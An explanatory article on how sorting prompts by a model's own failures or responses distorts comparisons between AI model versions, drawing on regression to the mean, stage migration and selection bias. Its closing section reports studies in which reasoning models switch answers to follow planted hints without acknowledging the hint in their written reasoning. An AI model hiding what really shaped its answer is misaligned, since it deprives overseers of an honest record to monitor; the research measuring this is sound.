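# Circular category definition in comparisons of AI model versions

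## What makes a category circular?

A category is circular when an evaluator sorts prompts or responses into it by some property, such as flattery, refusal or factual error, and then compares versions of an AI model on that same property. The sorting alone can make two versions that behave alike look different. It can also enlarge or reverse a real difference.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new chatbot flatters people less than the old one. An evaluator searches the old model's conversations and collects 500 that end in a flattering reply, such as one that praises a weak business plan or, with only the user's account of a quarrel, agrees that the other side was to blame. She removes that reply, gives the rest of each conversation to the new model, and finds flattery in 200 of the 500 new replies. She reports that flattery fell from 100% to 40%.

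The old model's 100% flattery rate results from her search, which excluded every conversation in which that model had behaved well, so it doesn't measure how often the model flatters. She does not know how often the old model would flatter if it answered the same 500 conversations again, or how often the new model flatters in the conversations she excluded. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a broadly similar test, in which Anthropic gave two new versions of Claude conversations where earlier versions had flattered the user.

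### The parts of a comparison

A prompt is everything a model reads before it answers, whether one question or a long conversation, and a response is what it writes back. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same prompt bluntly on one run and with flattery on the next. The prompt-level rate of a property such as flattery is the probability that a model's response to a given prompt shows that property, meaning the share of responses that would show it if the model answered the prompt over and over.

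Evaluators have to estimate this rate by running the prompt several times. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared two pairs of versions from the Llama and Qwen model families. Each model answered 2,000 exam questions ten times, and its accuracy on a question was the share of those ten answers that were correct. Ten runs still give only a rough estimate. A model that fails on a prompt 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of getting through ten runs without failing, and a 90% chance of getting through one. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) looks for signs that a prompt with no failures in a few runs will produce some in a longer series.

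A single run is stronger evidence on some tasks than on others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives an example in its *New Report*, a summary of its February 2026 guidance on the statistics of AI evaluation. A group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about tables of penguins and on a task of spotting invalid logical arguments, but their answers to any single penguin question were more consistent than their answers to any single logic question. Sorting prompts by one stored response is therefore more reliable for the penguin questions.

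A grader, which can be a person, a program or another language model, also has to decide whether each response has the property. Grading errors can be much larger than any difference between versions. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), one method of extracting answers from the models' written-out reasoning left four of five models below 25% accuracy, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. Better extraction methods raised average accuracy on the same outputs by 61 to 67 percentage points.

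The last part is the estimand, the exact quantity that a comparison is meant to estimate. Write $p_m(i)$ for the rate of model $m$ on prompt $i$. The difference between two versions on a set of prompts $S$ is then

$$D_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \left[p_{\text{new}}(i) - p_{\text{old}}(i)\right]$$

$D_S$ depends on the set $S$, so changing $S$ can change $D_S$ even when both models stay the same. NIST similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the first but not the second. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) defines two such targets for comparing models. One is $\mu(a) = E[Y(do(A=a))]$, the average outcome $Y$ if the whole target population used model $a$, regardless of which model people would have chosen. The other is $q(x,a)$, the average outcome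 of model $a$ in a particular context $x$. Both are reasonable targets, but an evaluator who averages over contexts picked because of how a model behaved in them is measuring neither.

### Four ways to close the circle

A category is circular when its membership depends on whether the responses being compared, or earlier responses from the same models, showed the property being measured.

The simplest way to make a category circular is to define it by one model's failures. An evaluator gathers the questions that the old version got wrong and puts them to both versions. The old version is then the defining model. The stored responses used to select the questions are the logged responses, and any that a model generates afterwards are fresh responses. Some benchmarks are built this way. *FLEX* (2025), which tests whether models stay fair when adversarial prompts push them towards bias, ran GPT-3.5,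 an older OpenAI model, five times on each scenario and dropped the scenario if three or more of the responses were fair. Any later score for GPT-3.5 on the remaining 3,145 items partly reflects that filter.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this kind of filter with 18 different models as the adversary, the model that determines which examples are too easy to keep. Stronger adversaries produced harder tests, but the ranking of the evaluated models was unstable and depended heavily on which adversary had done the filtering. In smaller experiments on two datasets that people had collected with a model in the loop, the adversary model performed disproportionately poorly.

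Evaluators can also define a category by each version's own responses, but then the two versions are scored on different prompts. For example, an evaluator might measure how often each version repeats a mistake on a second try, counting only the prompts that version got wrong the first time. If the old version got 300 prompts wrong and the new one got 100, the two rates come from different sets of prompts. The new version's 100 may be the hardest questions, which almost any model would get wrong twice.

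Sometimes an evaluator chooses a category only after seeing the responses. She reads both versions' responses, notices that the new version refuses more questions about medicines, makes "medicines" a category, and reports the difference in refusals from those same responses. With enough candidate topics, some will show a difference by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) addresses the same problem in audits of a model's errors, where the strongest of many patterns may be due to chance. Its method compares each pattern with decoys, which are shuffled versions of the properties under study. A pattern that passes must then hold up on held-out examples.

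*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of moves between versions of commercial models, defines its categories even more directly by the result. It groups test items into those that "reliably improved" and those that "reliably regressed", so the difference between versions determines which category an item belongs to. To guard against this, the analysis pools both versions' outcomes for each item, randomly reassigns them to the two versions, and redoes the entire classification. It repeats this 1,000 times to estimate how many items would count as changed by chance alone. The study reports reliable change only where the actual share of changed items exceeds the 95th percentile of the shares from the shuffled data.

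A category can also be circular when the same grader defines it and scores the results. A grader that misclassifies warmth as flattery will pick out the old model's warmest replies, then score a cooler new model as flattering less. Errors in an answer key can cause the same problem. *CoverBench* (2024), a benchmark for checking complicated claims against evidence, avoids selecting examples by model mistakes because this would find hard examples but also a larger share whose official answer is wrong. Phang and colleagues found a similar problem in their own filtered sets, which contained too many examples on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models depended on the most contentious labels.

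These faults can easily occur together. The evaluator with the 500 conversations defined her set by one model's failures. If she used the same program to find the flattery and to count it, she has the grader problem too.

### Sorting that does no harm

Evaluators routinely sort prompts without creating circular categories. Anthropic, for example, divided about 38,000 conversations in which people asked for personal guidance into nine domains. It found flattery in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Topic is evidently a strong predictor of flattery, but the categories are not circular, because a question about a marriage goes under "relationships" whether or not the model flatters. Sorting by the language or length of the opening prompt is not circular either, for the same reason.

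A similar problem arises in neuroscience. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, by Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, points out that choosing a brain region purely by anatomy, such as the amygdala, cannot bias the activity measured there, but choosing the spots that were most active can. Selection is harmless, according to the paper, when the results are statistically independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis, which assumes that the effect does not exist. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, by Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), describes the opposite case, in which the criterion is retrospective and "inherently relevant to the statistical outcome".

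Some categories depend on the model's responses even though they appear not to. In Anthropic's data, the flattery rate was 18% in conversations where the user pushed back against Claude and 9% in the rest. Users push back in reply to what the model has just said, so a blunter version would probably provoke more pushback. Comparing two versions only on conversations with pushback would then mean comparing different users with different disagreements. The same problem can arise with the number of turns in a conversation, the user's final rating, and topic labels based on the model's replies as well as the user's messages.

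### Two faults that resemble it

Circular category definition is easy to confuse with train-test contamination, in which benchmark questions appear in a model's training data and inflate its score. Evaluators can guard against contamination by keeping the test data secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that tests models on datasets their developers cannot see. Secrecy does not prevent circularity, however. If the hidden dataset consists of the old model's failures, the comparison favours the new model even if neither was trained on any of the items.

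A model that grades its own answers creates another, separate problem. It may label those answers too favourably, and this bias would remain even if the prompts were sampled at random. In the opening example, the error came from the choice of conversations, so the evaluator could use human graders who never make a mistake and still report a fall from 100% to 40%.

### True of the set, wrong about the models

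Two separate things can go wrong when someone reads a result from a circular category as a claim about the models in general. Let $P$ stand for the prompts that people send in ordinary use, and let $\hat{D}_S$ be the difference that the evaluator reports. Her distance from the general truth splits into two parts:

$$\hat{D}_S - D_P = (\hat{D}_S - D_S) + (D_S - D_P)$$

$\hat{D}_S - D_S$ is the error in the measured difference on the selected prompts. Some of this error is due to chance in any experiment, and bias is the average error that would remain if the evaluator repeated the whole experiment many times. Suppose both models flatter with a probability of 10% on each of 1,000 prompts. The evaluator selects the roughly 100 prompts on which the old model happened to flatter, so she records a rate of 100% for the old model and about 10% for the new one. But the old model's true rate on those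 prompts is also 10%, and if she sampled new responses, it would flatter in about 10% of them (statisticians call this regression to the mean). Her 90-point difference is therefore wrong even for the prompts she selected, where the true difference is zero.

The part $D_S - D_P$ involves no error of measurement. Suppose now that neither model ever wavers:

| Prompts | Number | Old model | New model |
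|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrels with a partner | 100 | always flatters | never flatters |
| Business plans | 100 | never flatters | always flatters |
| Everything else | 800 | never flatters | never flatters |

The old model flatters on 100% of the prompts in its own failure set, and the new model flatters on 0% of them. The difference would stay at 100 points even if the evaluator generated more responses and graded them perfectly, because the two models do differ that much on quarrels. Over all 1,000 prompts, both flatter 10% of the time. If she had started with the new model's failures, she would have found an equally reliable difference in the other direction.

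Kriegeskorte and colleagues make the same distinction between selectively reporting accurate results and distorting estimates. The two problems need different fixes. Collecting new responses from both models can remove the old model's guaranteed 100%, provided the grading is sound, but it doesn't make an unrepresentative set any more representative.

A test set can also be unrepresentative without being circular. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) uses the term evaluation bias for test data that do not match the target population. It cites two collections of face images, Adience and IJB-A, in which dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the pictures. A high score on those collections could be accurate and still be poor evidence of how a system would treat dark-skinned women. Circular sorting produces a similar mismatch, but one that depends on the behaviour of one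 of the model versions being compared.

Developers sometimes acknowledge the mismatch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on one test set, which OpenAI built around cases that its existing models handled less than ideally, do not represent average traffic. Estimating $D_P$ itself requires representative prompts, drawn from real use without regard to how any model answered them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, pursue that aim by taking conversations from a previous deployment, keeping the opening of each one and regenerating the next response.

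## Why can two equally good models look different on one model's failures?

A model usually handles most prompts well and struggles with a minority, and chance affects whether it fails on each one. Suppose an old model, A, answers 1,000 prompts, and the grader makes no mistakes. A has a 5% chance of failing on each of 900 prompts and a 50% chance on each of the other 100, so its expected failure rate is 9.5%. A failure could be flattery, a needless refusal or a factual error.

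### One stored response per prompt

The evaluator stores one response from A to each prompt and keeps the prompts where that response failed. She can expect about 95 of them, 45 from the easy prompts (5% of 900) and 50 from the hard ones (half of 100). She then gives these prompts to a new model, B.

If B has the same failure rate as A on every prompt, it will fail on about 2.25 of the 45 easy prompts and about 25 of the 50 hard ones. That is 27.25 failures out of 95, or 28.7%. The evaluator would report that failures fell from 100% to 28.7%, although B is no better than A.

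B's 28.7% is a sound estimate of how often B fails on these prompts, but the 100% again results from how the prompts were selected. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), a paper on how researchers report the failures of language systems, makes this point about test sets built from a target model's errors. If a model makes any errors, someone can probably build a test set on which it scores zero, so that score is meaningless as a measure of what the model can do.

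If the evaluator reruns A on the same 95 prompts, A also fails about 28.7% of them, and the difference between the models disappears. A's overall failure rate hasn't changed. On the first run, A passed the other 905 prompts, 855 easy and 50 hard. If she reruns those too, A will fail about 68 of them, which with the 27 failures among the original 95 brings the total back to 95. She had looked only at the prompts A first failed, where its failure rate fell from 100% to 28.7%, and not at those it first passed, where the rate rose from zero to 7.5%.

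According to *Regression to the mean* (2005), a guide for epidemiologists, this effect is more noticeable when there is more measurement error and when only people chosen by their first measurement are followed up. The evaluator's design meets both conditions. A single yes-or-no response is a very noisy measurement of a failure rate, and she followed up only the failures.

Collecting more prompts would not help her. With 100,000 prompts in the same proportions, she would have about 9,500 logged failures, and B would still fail on 28.7% of them. The larger sample would only narrow the margin of error around a misleading difference. Even with 95 prompts, an ordinary significance test that treated the 100% failure rate as a real measurement would show overwhelming evidence of improvement.

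### When the models struggle with different prompts

In a second case, B's 100 hard prompts are all easy for A. B still fails 9.5% of the time overall, with a failure rate of 0.5 on those 100 prompts and 0.05 on the rest. The evaluator again takes A's 95 logged failures. About 50 of them are hard for A and easy for B, about 5 are hard for B and easy for A, and the other 40 are easy for both. On average, B will fail on 2.5 of the first group, 2.5 of the second and 2 of the third, which is 7 out of 95, or 7.4%.

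This time, running A again only partly fixes the comparison. A's failure rate drops from 100% to 28.7%, as before, but B's is 7.4%. That leaves a gap of 21.3 percentage points between two models that fail equally often overall. The gap remains because more than half of the selected prompts are hard for A, and they are still hard when A runs again.

Two biases contribute to the apparent fall from 100% to 7.4%. Chance in the logged response accounts for 71.3 points, and real differences in which prompts are hard for each model account for the other 21.3.

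The second layer can also occur without the first, when the models' answers never vary from run to run. Different weak spots may partly explain why Phang and colleagues found that adversarially collected test sets lowered the adversary model's performance more than that of other models, though chance in the adversary model's training could also contribute.

A similar problem arises when researchers select people by one measure and then study them on another. *Regressive research*, a paper on experiments about unconscious mental processes, illustrates this with a simulation of 200 participants, each with an awareness score and a performance score. The two scores correlate at only 0.28, so participants who stand out on one will usually stand out much less on the other. A's logged failure and B's response to the same prompt are also imperfectly related measures.

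### The general result

The same reasoning works for any set of prompts. Write $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the two models' failure rates on a prompt. The prompt enters the category if A's logged response fails, which happens with probability $p_A$. If A answers again, it fails with probability $p_A$ once more, because the fresh response doesn't depend on how the first one turned out. So the share of all prompts that enter the category and then produce a second failure is the mean of $p_A^2$. Dividing by the share that enter the category at all gives the expected failure rate when A runs again:

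$$\text{rerun A} = \frac{\text{mean}(p_A^2)}{\text{mean}(p_A)} = \text{mean}(p_A) + \frac{\text{Var}(p_A)}{\text{mean}(p_A)}$$

The second form follows because the variance, $\text{Var}(p_A)$, equals the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The variance measures how unevenly A's failures are spread over the prompts. If A had the same failure rate on every prompt, the variance would be zero and A would fall all the way back to its overall rate. In the example, the variance is 0.018225. Dividing it by the overall rate of 0.095 gives 0.192, and adding the overall rate gives 0.287.

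The extra 19.2 points come from the mix of prompts in the category. A prompt with a failure rate of 0.5 is ten times as likely to enter as one with a rate of 0.05, so the share of hard prompts rises from 10% of the original thousand to about 53% of those selected.

For B, the chance of entering the category is still $p_A$, but the chance of failing afterwards is $p_B$:

$$\text{B} = \frac{\text{mean}(p_A\,p_B)}{\text{mean}(p_A)} = \text{mean}(p_B) + \frac{\text{Cov}(p_A, p_B)}{\text{mean}(p_A)}$$

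The covariance, $\text{Cov}(p_A, p_B)$, is positive if B tends to fail on the prompts where A fails, zero if their failure rates have no linear relation, and negative if B tends to do well where A does badly. When the models have separate sets of hard prompts, the covariance is −0.002025, so B fails on 7.4% of the selected prompts, compared with 9.5% overall.

If both models have the same overall failure rate, the gap that remains after fresh responses is

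$$\text{rerun A} - \text{B} = \frac{\text{Var}(p_A) - \text{Cov}(p_A, p_B)}{\text{mean}(p_A)}$$

The gap is zero when the two models have the same failure rate on every prompt, because the covariance then equals the variance. It usually grows as the models differ more in which prompts they tend to fail. In every row below, B fails 9.5% of the time overall, and A fails on 28.7% of the selected prompts when it runs again.

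| Where B fails | B's rate on A's logged failures | Rerun A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate as A on every prompt | 28.7% | 0 points |
| 100 hard prompts, 50 of them also hard for A | 18.0% | 10.7 points |
| 100 hard prompts, 10 of them also hard for A | 9.5% | 19.2 points |
| 100 hard prompts, none of them hard for A | 7.4% | 21.3 points |
| Only on A's hard prompts, at a rate of 0.95 | 50.0% | −21.3 points |

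With 10 shared failures, the overlap is what chance alone would produce, and B fails on A's failed prompts at its usual rate of 9.5%. So B looks better than A on these prompts even if it does no better on them than on other prompts.

Selecting on the old model's failures does not always make the new model look better. In the last row, all of B's failures are on prompts that were already hard for A, so B looks much worse on A's failures even though it fails no more often than A overall.

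### Scores on a scale

Many evaluations use a rating, such as a flattery score from 0 to 100, instead of a yes or no. Medical statisticians have long had a formula for the equivalent problem, in which a clinic picks out patients with high readings and measures them again. If the scores follow a bell curve, with the same average and the same spread on both occasions, then

$$\text{expected fall} = \text{SD} \times (1 - \text{correlation}) \times \frac{\phi(z)}{1 - \Phi(z)}$$

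SD is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The correlation is between patients' first and second scores, and $z$ is the selection cutoff, in standard deviations above the average. $\phi(z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the distribution below the cutoff. The ratio in the formula is how far the average selected patient is above the overall average, also in standard deviations. It is about 1.4 when the top fifth of patients are selected.

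Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, checked the formula on simulated medical costs with an average of $5,000 and a standard deviation of $1,350. Without any treatment, costs in the most expensive fifth fell by about $1,417 when the correlation between the two years was 0.25, and by about $472 when it was 0.75. The formula matched the simulated falls to within a dollar.

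The effect can be large in real records too. Linden reports costs for health-plan members with any of three chronic diseases over two years when no programme was running. In the first year, the most expensive fifth cost an average of roughly $20,000 to $27,000 each, depending on the disease. The next year, the same people cost about $7,000 to $10,000. Costs for the cheapest fifth rose from under $300 each to between $4,700 and $8,000. A company that had sold the health plan a programme for its most expensive members could have claimed credit for the fall in their costs.

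For language models, the two layers correspond to two correlations. Suppose flattery scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the evaluator selects the top fifth of A's responses. If A's scores on two runs correlate at 0.75, A's average will fall by about 7 points when it runs again on the same prompts. If A's scores correlate with B's at only 0.25, B will score about 21 points below A's logged average on those prompts. The other 14 points of that gap arise because the two models tend to flatter on different prompts, even though both flatter equally on average.

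The yes-or-no example works the same way. Two responses from A to the same prompt correlate at about 0.21, so when A runs again on the prompts it failed, its failure rate moves about 79% of the way back to the overall rate. It starts at 100%, which is 90.5 points above the overall rate, and falls to 28.7%.

The bell-curve formula is less reliable on lopsided data. Linden tried it on 34 people in poor physical health, from the untreated half of a health-coaching study. The formula predicted that their health scores would rise by 3.38 points in three months, but they rose by 8.28. Language models' failure rates are often lopsided too, with many prompts near zero and a few much higher. The formulas that use variance and covariance don't assume the data follow a bell curve, so they suit failures better, but an evaluator needs repeated responses to estimate the variance and covariance.

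Repeated responses can also make the selection less noisy. Linden recommends choosing patients by the average of several readings, so that one unusual reading counts for less. Suppose the evaluator logs two responses from A to each prompt and keeps only the prompts where both failed. That leaves about 27 prompts. When A runs again, it fails on 46.3% of them, compared with 28.7% when she selected on a single failure, so the first layer shrinks from 71.3 points to 53.7.

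The second layer, however, has grown. Nearly all of the 27 prompts are now hard for A, but the version of B with separate weak spots fails on only 5.4% of them, so the gap after fresh responses nearly doubles, from 21.3 points to 40.9. Choosing A's failures more carefully has made the set even less like the original thousand prompts. Run splitting, which uses some of A's responses to define the category and others to score it, also addresses only the first layer.

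### The triumph of mediocrity

Statisticians knew about this trap long before anyone tested a language model. Stigler (1997), in *Regression towards the mean, historically considered*, credits its discovery to the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who used data on human height and wrote of a "Law of Regression" in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*. The economist Friedman (1992), in *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?*, recalls that the sons of tall fathers tended to be shorter than their fathers, but the fathers of tall sons also tended to be shorter than their sons. The first fact doesn't prove that families were drifting towards average height, because by the same reasoning the second would prove that they were drifting away from it.

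Horace Secrist, a professor of economics and statistics at Northwestern University, made this mistake in his 1933 book *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business*. He and his assistants had spent ten years studying department stores and businesses in 73 other fields. Secrist grouped firms by their first-year performance on measures such as profits and expenses, then plotted each group's average over the following years. The top groups' averages fell, the bottom groups' averages rose, and the gap between them narrowed. He concluded that free competition was making mediocrity the rule, and he recommended that the government protect the better firms.

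Secrist had asked 38 economists and statisticians to look over his results. According to Mind Matters (2021), the *American Economic Review* called his approach "thoroughly scientific".

Harold Hotelling, a mathematical statistician, reviewed the book that December and explained that the lines converged because of how Secrist grouped the firms. A firm that led its field in the first year often had good luck as well as good management, and the luck didn't last. In the passage that Friedman quotes, Hotelling pointed out that the lines would have spread apart if Secrist had sorted the same firms by their results in the final year. To show that firms were really becoming more alike, Secrist needed to show that the spread among individual firms was shrinking, which his group averages did not measure.

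Secrist objected, and Hotelling (1934) answered him with a theorem. Suppose the spread among firms stays the same from year to year, and firms' results in successive years have a correlation of $r$. If someone sorts the firms into narrow groups by one year's results, the variance among the group averages will fall to about $r^2$ of its original value the following year. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls to a quarter, so the lines on Secrist's chart would be half as far apart, even though the firms differed as much as ever. Hotelling thought Secrist had spent a decade laboriously demonstrating a mathematical result.

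Hotelling conceded that a careful reader might find a correct claim in the book, but he thought that claim was trivial and that the interesting one most readers would take away was false. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* makes a similar criticism of research on language models. It is trivially true that a model does badly on examples chosen because it gets them wrong, but readers easily mistake this for a discovery about the model.

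Friedman was Hotelling's student shortly after the review came out, and he later applied its lesson in his own work on incomes. He separated a person's income into a permanent part and a transitory part. Studies of household budgets had sorted families by their income in a single year and found that the poorest spent the largest share of it. But many families in the lowest group were having an unusually bad year and kept spending in line with their normal income. In the evaluator's experiment, A's failure rate on a prompt corresponds to permanent income, and the luck of the logged response corresponds to the transitory part.

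### Swapping the defining model

Hotelling's suggestion of sorting by the last year can be adapted into a simple test, the reverse grouping check. The evaluator repeats the comparison with categories defined by the other model and sees whether the difference changes sign. When A and B have identical failure rates, selecting A's logged failures makes B look 71.3 points better. If the evaluator instead logs one response from B to each of the 1,000 prompts and selects B's failures, B fails 100% of the time, A fails 28.7% of the time, and A looks 71.3 points better. The two results can't both be true of the models in general.

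But this kind of reversal isn't evidence that the models are equal. The model whose failures define the category starts with a 100% failure rate on it, so the sign of the difference will flip even if B is far better. The evaluator learns more from the check if she collects fresh responses from both models in both directions. The table shows this version of the check for four different models B.

| Model B | Overall rate (A, B) | On A's failures (A, B) | On B's failures (A, B) |
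|---|---|---|---|
| Half of A's rate on every prompt | 9.5%, 4.75% | 28.7%, 14.3% | 28.7%, 14.3% |
| 100 hard prompts, none shared with A | 9.5%, 9.5% | 28.7%, 7.4% | 7.4%, 28.7% |
| 50 hard prompts, none shared with A | 9.5%, 7.25% | 28.7%, 6.2% | 8.1%, 20.5% |
| Fails only on A's hard prompts, at a rate of 0.95 | 9.5%, 9.5% | 28.7%, 50.0% | 50.0%, 95.0% |

The check works well in the first two rows. A real improvement on every prompt has the same sign whichever model defines the category, and a difference that comes only from the models' separate weak spots changes sign. But the sign also changes in the third row, where B does fail less often than A, and it stays the same in the fourth, where the models fail equally often. A change of sign shows that the result depends on which model defined the category, but neither outcome establishes which model is better overall.

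When two models have the same overall failure rate, the model that did not define the category still comes out ahead on average across the two directions (B on A's failures and A on B's). Its advantages in the two directions add up to $\text{Var}(p_A - p_B)/\text{mean}(p_A)$, which is positive unless the models have identical rates on every prompt. In the fourth row, B looks 21.3 points worse on A's failures, but A looks 45 points better on B's.

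Friedman met the same difficulty in a dispute about national economies. A book on productivity had argued that industrial countries were converging, and a reviewer thought a chart confirmed this because it showed that the countries furthest behind in 1950 had grown fastest by 1979. Friedman redrew the chart with the countries ordered by their 1979 productivity. Japan and the United States still fitted the convergence account, but the other 14 countries showed no statistically significant relation. He still thought the book was right, because if luck alone had produced the original pattern, the redrawn chart should have shown a much stronger relation in the opposite direction. The book also contained the evidence Hotelling had asked for, a falling spread in productivity across all 16 countries. However, the economist Moses Abramovitz pointed out to Friedman that better data in later years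 might explain part of the fall before 1940.

The evaluator can avoid grouping in the same way. If she has logged one response from each model to all 1,000 prompts, she can count each model's failures. Two models that both fail 9.5% of the time will each have about 95 failures, whichever prompts they fail. She can only do this if she kept the prompts that A passed.

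## What goes wrong when each model's own responses set its categories?

When each version's own responses determine which category a prompt falls into, the same category can contain different prompts for each version, even if both versions received the same full set. A category's average can then change even when the answers do not.

### When one answer changes group

In a hypothetical comparison, two models make the same five mistakes on the same five prompts, and a grader rates the mistakes 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 for severity. The old model warns that it may be wrong in each of the three worst answers. The new model gives the same answers but includes the warning only in the two worst.

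| | Without a warning | With a warning | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1, 3 (mean 2) | 5, 7, 9 (mean 7) | mean 5 |
| New model | 1, 3, 5 (mean 3) | 7, 9 (mean 8) | mean 5 |

If the evaluator reports the two groups separately, the new model seems to make worse mistakes both with and without a warning, although the mistakes are the same. The answer rated 5 was milder than the average of the group it left and more severe than the average of the group it joined, so moving it raised both averages. The overall mean stays at 5 because the group sizes changed too. The new model gave one fewer warning, which the evaluator would find by counting warnings rather than averaging severity.

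Medical researchers call this the Will Rogers phenomenon. *The Will Rogers phenomenon, breast cancer and race* traces the name to the American humorist's joke that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states.

*The Will Rogers Phenomenon* (Feinstein, Sosin and Wells, 1985) shows how reclassifying lung cancer patients can make survival seem to improve. Doctors assign each patient a stage according to how far the cancer has spread. Patients first treated in 1977 had higher six-month survival rates in each of the three main stages than patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. But the later patients also had new kinds of scan, which found spread that doctors would once have missed. Patients with newly visible spread moved from a less advanced stage to a more advanced one. They were sicker than the other patients in the first stage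 and healthier than those already in the second, so moving them raised the survival rate in both stages without anyone living longer. When Feinstein and colleagues sorted all the patients by symptoms, which the new scans didn't affect, the two periods had similar survival rates.

The 1977 patients also had higher survival as a group, which movement between stages cannot explain. *The Will Rogers phenomenon* reports that they had a favourable shift in "zero time", the point from which researchers count survival. Migration between categories therefore cannot change an overall rate, but the rate can still mislead if the two groups differed from the start.

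New staging rules can move patients between stages, just as a new scanner can. *Relative prognostic value of TNM7 vs TNM6 in staging oesophageal cancer* applied two editions of the rules to the same patients. The newer edition moved 11.9% of them to a different stage, which significantly changed survival rates for the two early stages. An evaluator who revises her definition of a "serious" error between two model releases could produce the same effect.

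### Scoring two versions on different prompts

Even with a fixed definition, a better model can look worse. In the earlier example of second tries, the old version gets 300 questions wrong on the first try and the new one gets 100 wrong. Suppose both versions answer the same 1,000 questions, and the 100 that the new version misses are among the 300 that the old one misses.

| First answers | Questions | Old version wrong twice | New version wrong twice |
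|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Only the old version wrong | 200 | 60 | 0 |
| Both right | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 90 |

The new version repeats a larger share of its mistakes because it learned to answer the easier questions the first time. It repeats 90 of its 100 mistakes, or 90%, while the old version repeats 150 of its 300, or 50%. These rates make the new version seem much worse at correcting itself, but the two versions do equally well on the 100 questions where both had a second try. The new version ends up wrong on 9% of all questions, compared with 15% for the old one.

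Both versions answered the same 1,000 questions, so the comparison was fair until the evaluator kept only each version's own mistakes. By doing so, she conditioned on a post-treatment variable, meaning one that the treatment may have changed. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn political scientists about this error. A drug trial would make the same error if it compared pain only among patients who were still ill after a month, because an effective drug would leave only the most stubborn cases in its group. Here the treatment is the model version, which can change whether a response is wrong, is a refusal or carries a warning. It can also change how many factual claims a response makes, so an error rate per claim has the same weakness.

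One solution is to sort cases by what would happen under both treatments, which Frangakis and Rubin (2002) called principal stratification. The first three rows of the table are grouped this way. A question that both versions get wrong at first belongs in the top row whichever version the evaluator is scoring, so comparing the versions within that row is fair. Medical researchers usually can't observe such groups directly because each patient gets only one treatment, but an evaluator can give every prompt to both versions and count how many fall in each group.

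She should then publish the whole cross-table, with overall rates beside the conditional ones. The top row alone would show both versions repeating 90% of their mistakes and omit the 200 questions that the new version got right the first time. Cancer researchers have a similar reason to look at all patients together. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?*, a paper on how thoroughly lung surgeons examine lymph nodes, notes that stage migration can distort survival within a stage but not across the whole cohort.

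### Do models admit using a hint?

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Safety researchers hope to catch bad behaviour by reading it, but this works only if the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. In a common test, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question and look for answers that change to the hinted option. They then count how often the reasoning behind those changed answers mentions the hint's influence.

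The best-known figures come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), that paper found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted using a hint in 25% of the cases where one influenced its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Each percentage covers only the questions where a hint influenced that particular model.

Chua and Evans (2025) published enough figures in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* to show how much this matters. They told models that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. They kept the questions where the model switched to that answer, and asked another model to judge whether the first model had acknowledged the professor's influence in its reasoning. The table covers only questions where the professor's answer differed from the model's original one. Its last column is the switching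 rate multiplied by the share of switches where the model did not acknowledge that influence.

| Model | Switched to the professor's answer | Admitted the influence, among switches | Switched without admitting it, among all eligible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 18.7% | 59.4% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3% | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 8.1% | 68.2% | 2.6% |
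| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.7% | 13.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 7.0% | 2.4% | 6.8% |

DeepSeek-R1 looks about 25 times as open as GPT-4o when judged by admission rate. But R1 switched to the professor's answer far more often, so the two models switched without admitting the influence on a similar share of questions. R1 has both a higher admission rate and a smaller share of these silent switches than DeepSeek-V3, which was built from the same base model. Chua and Evans's main conclusion is that reasoning models admit influence more often than their ordinary counterparts. In all three of their model pairs, the reasoning model also makes fewer silent switches when the hint is a professor's opinion.

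The two measures don't always favour the same model. In another test, the prompt included the same question with a wrong answer marked as correct. Qwen's reasoning model, QwQ, admitted the influence in 13.6% of its switches, and the ordinary Qwen model never did. But QwQ also switched on 15.4% of questions, compared with 7.4% for the ordinary model, so its silent switches were more common, at 13.3% of questions against 7.4%.

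Two models can have the same admission rate even though they switch answers at very different rates. When the user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", DeepSeek-R1 switched its answer on 4.5% of questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 43.1%, but neither model ever admitted that the reply had changed its answer.

Chua and Evans also checked for the opposite error, in which a model attributes an answer to the hint when it would have given that answer anyway. Gemini's reasoning model had the highest admission rate for the professor's hint, but it had switched its answer in only 24.3% of the cases where it claimed to have been influenced, compared with 63.0% for DeepSeek-R1. A model that attributed every answer to the professor's hint would score 100% on admission, so an evaluator also needs to see the answers that did not switch.

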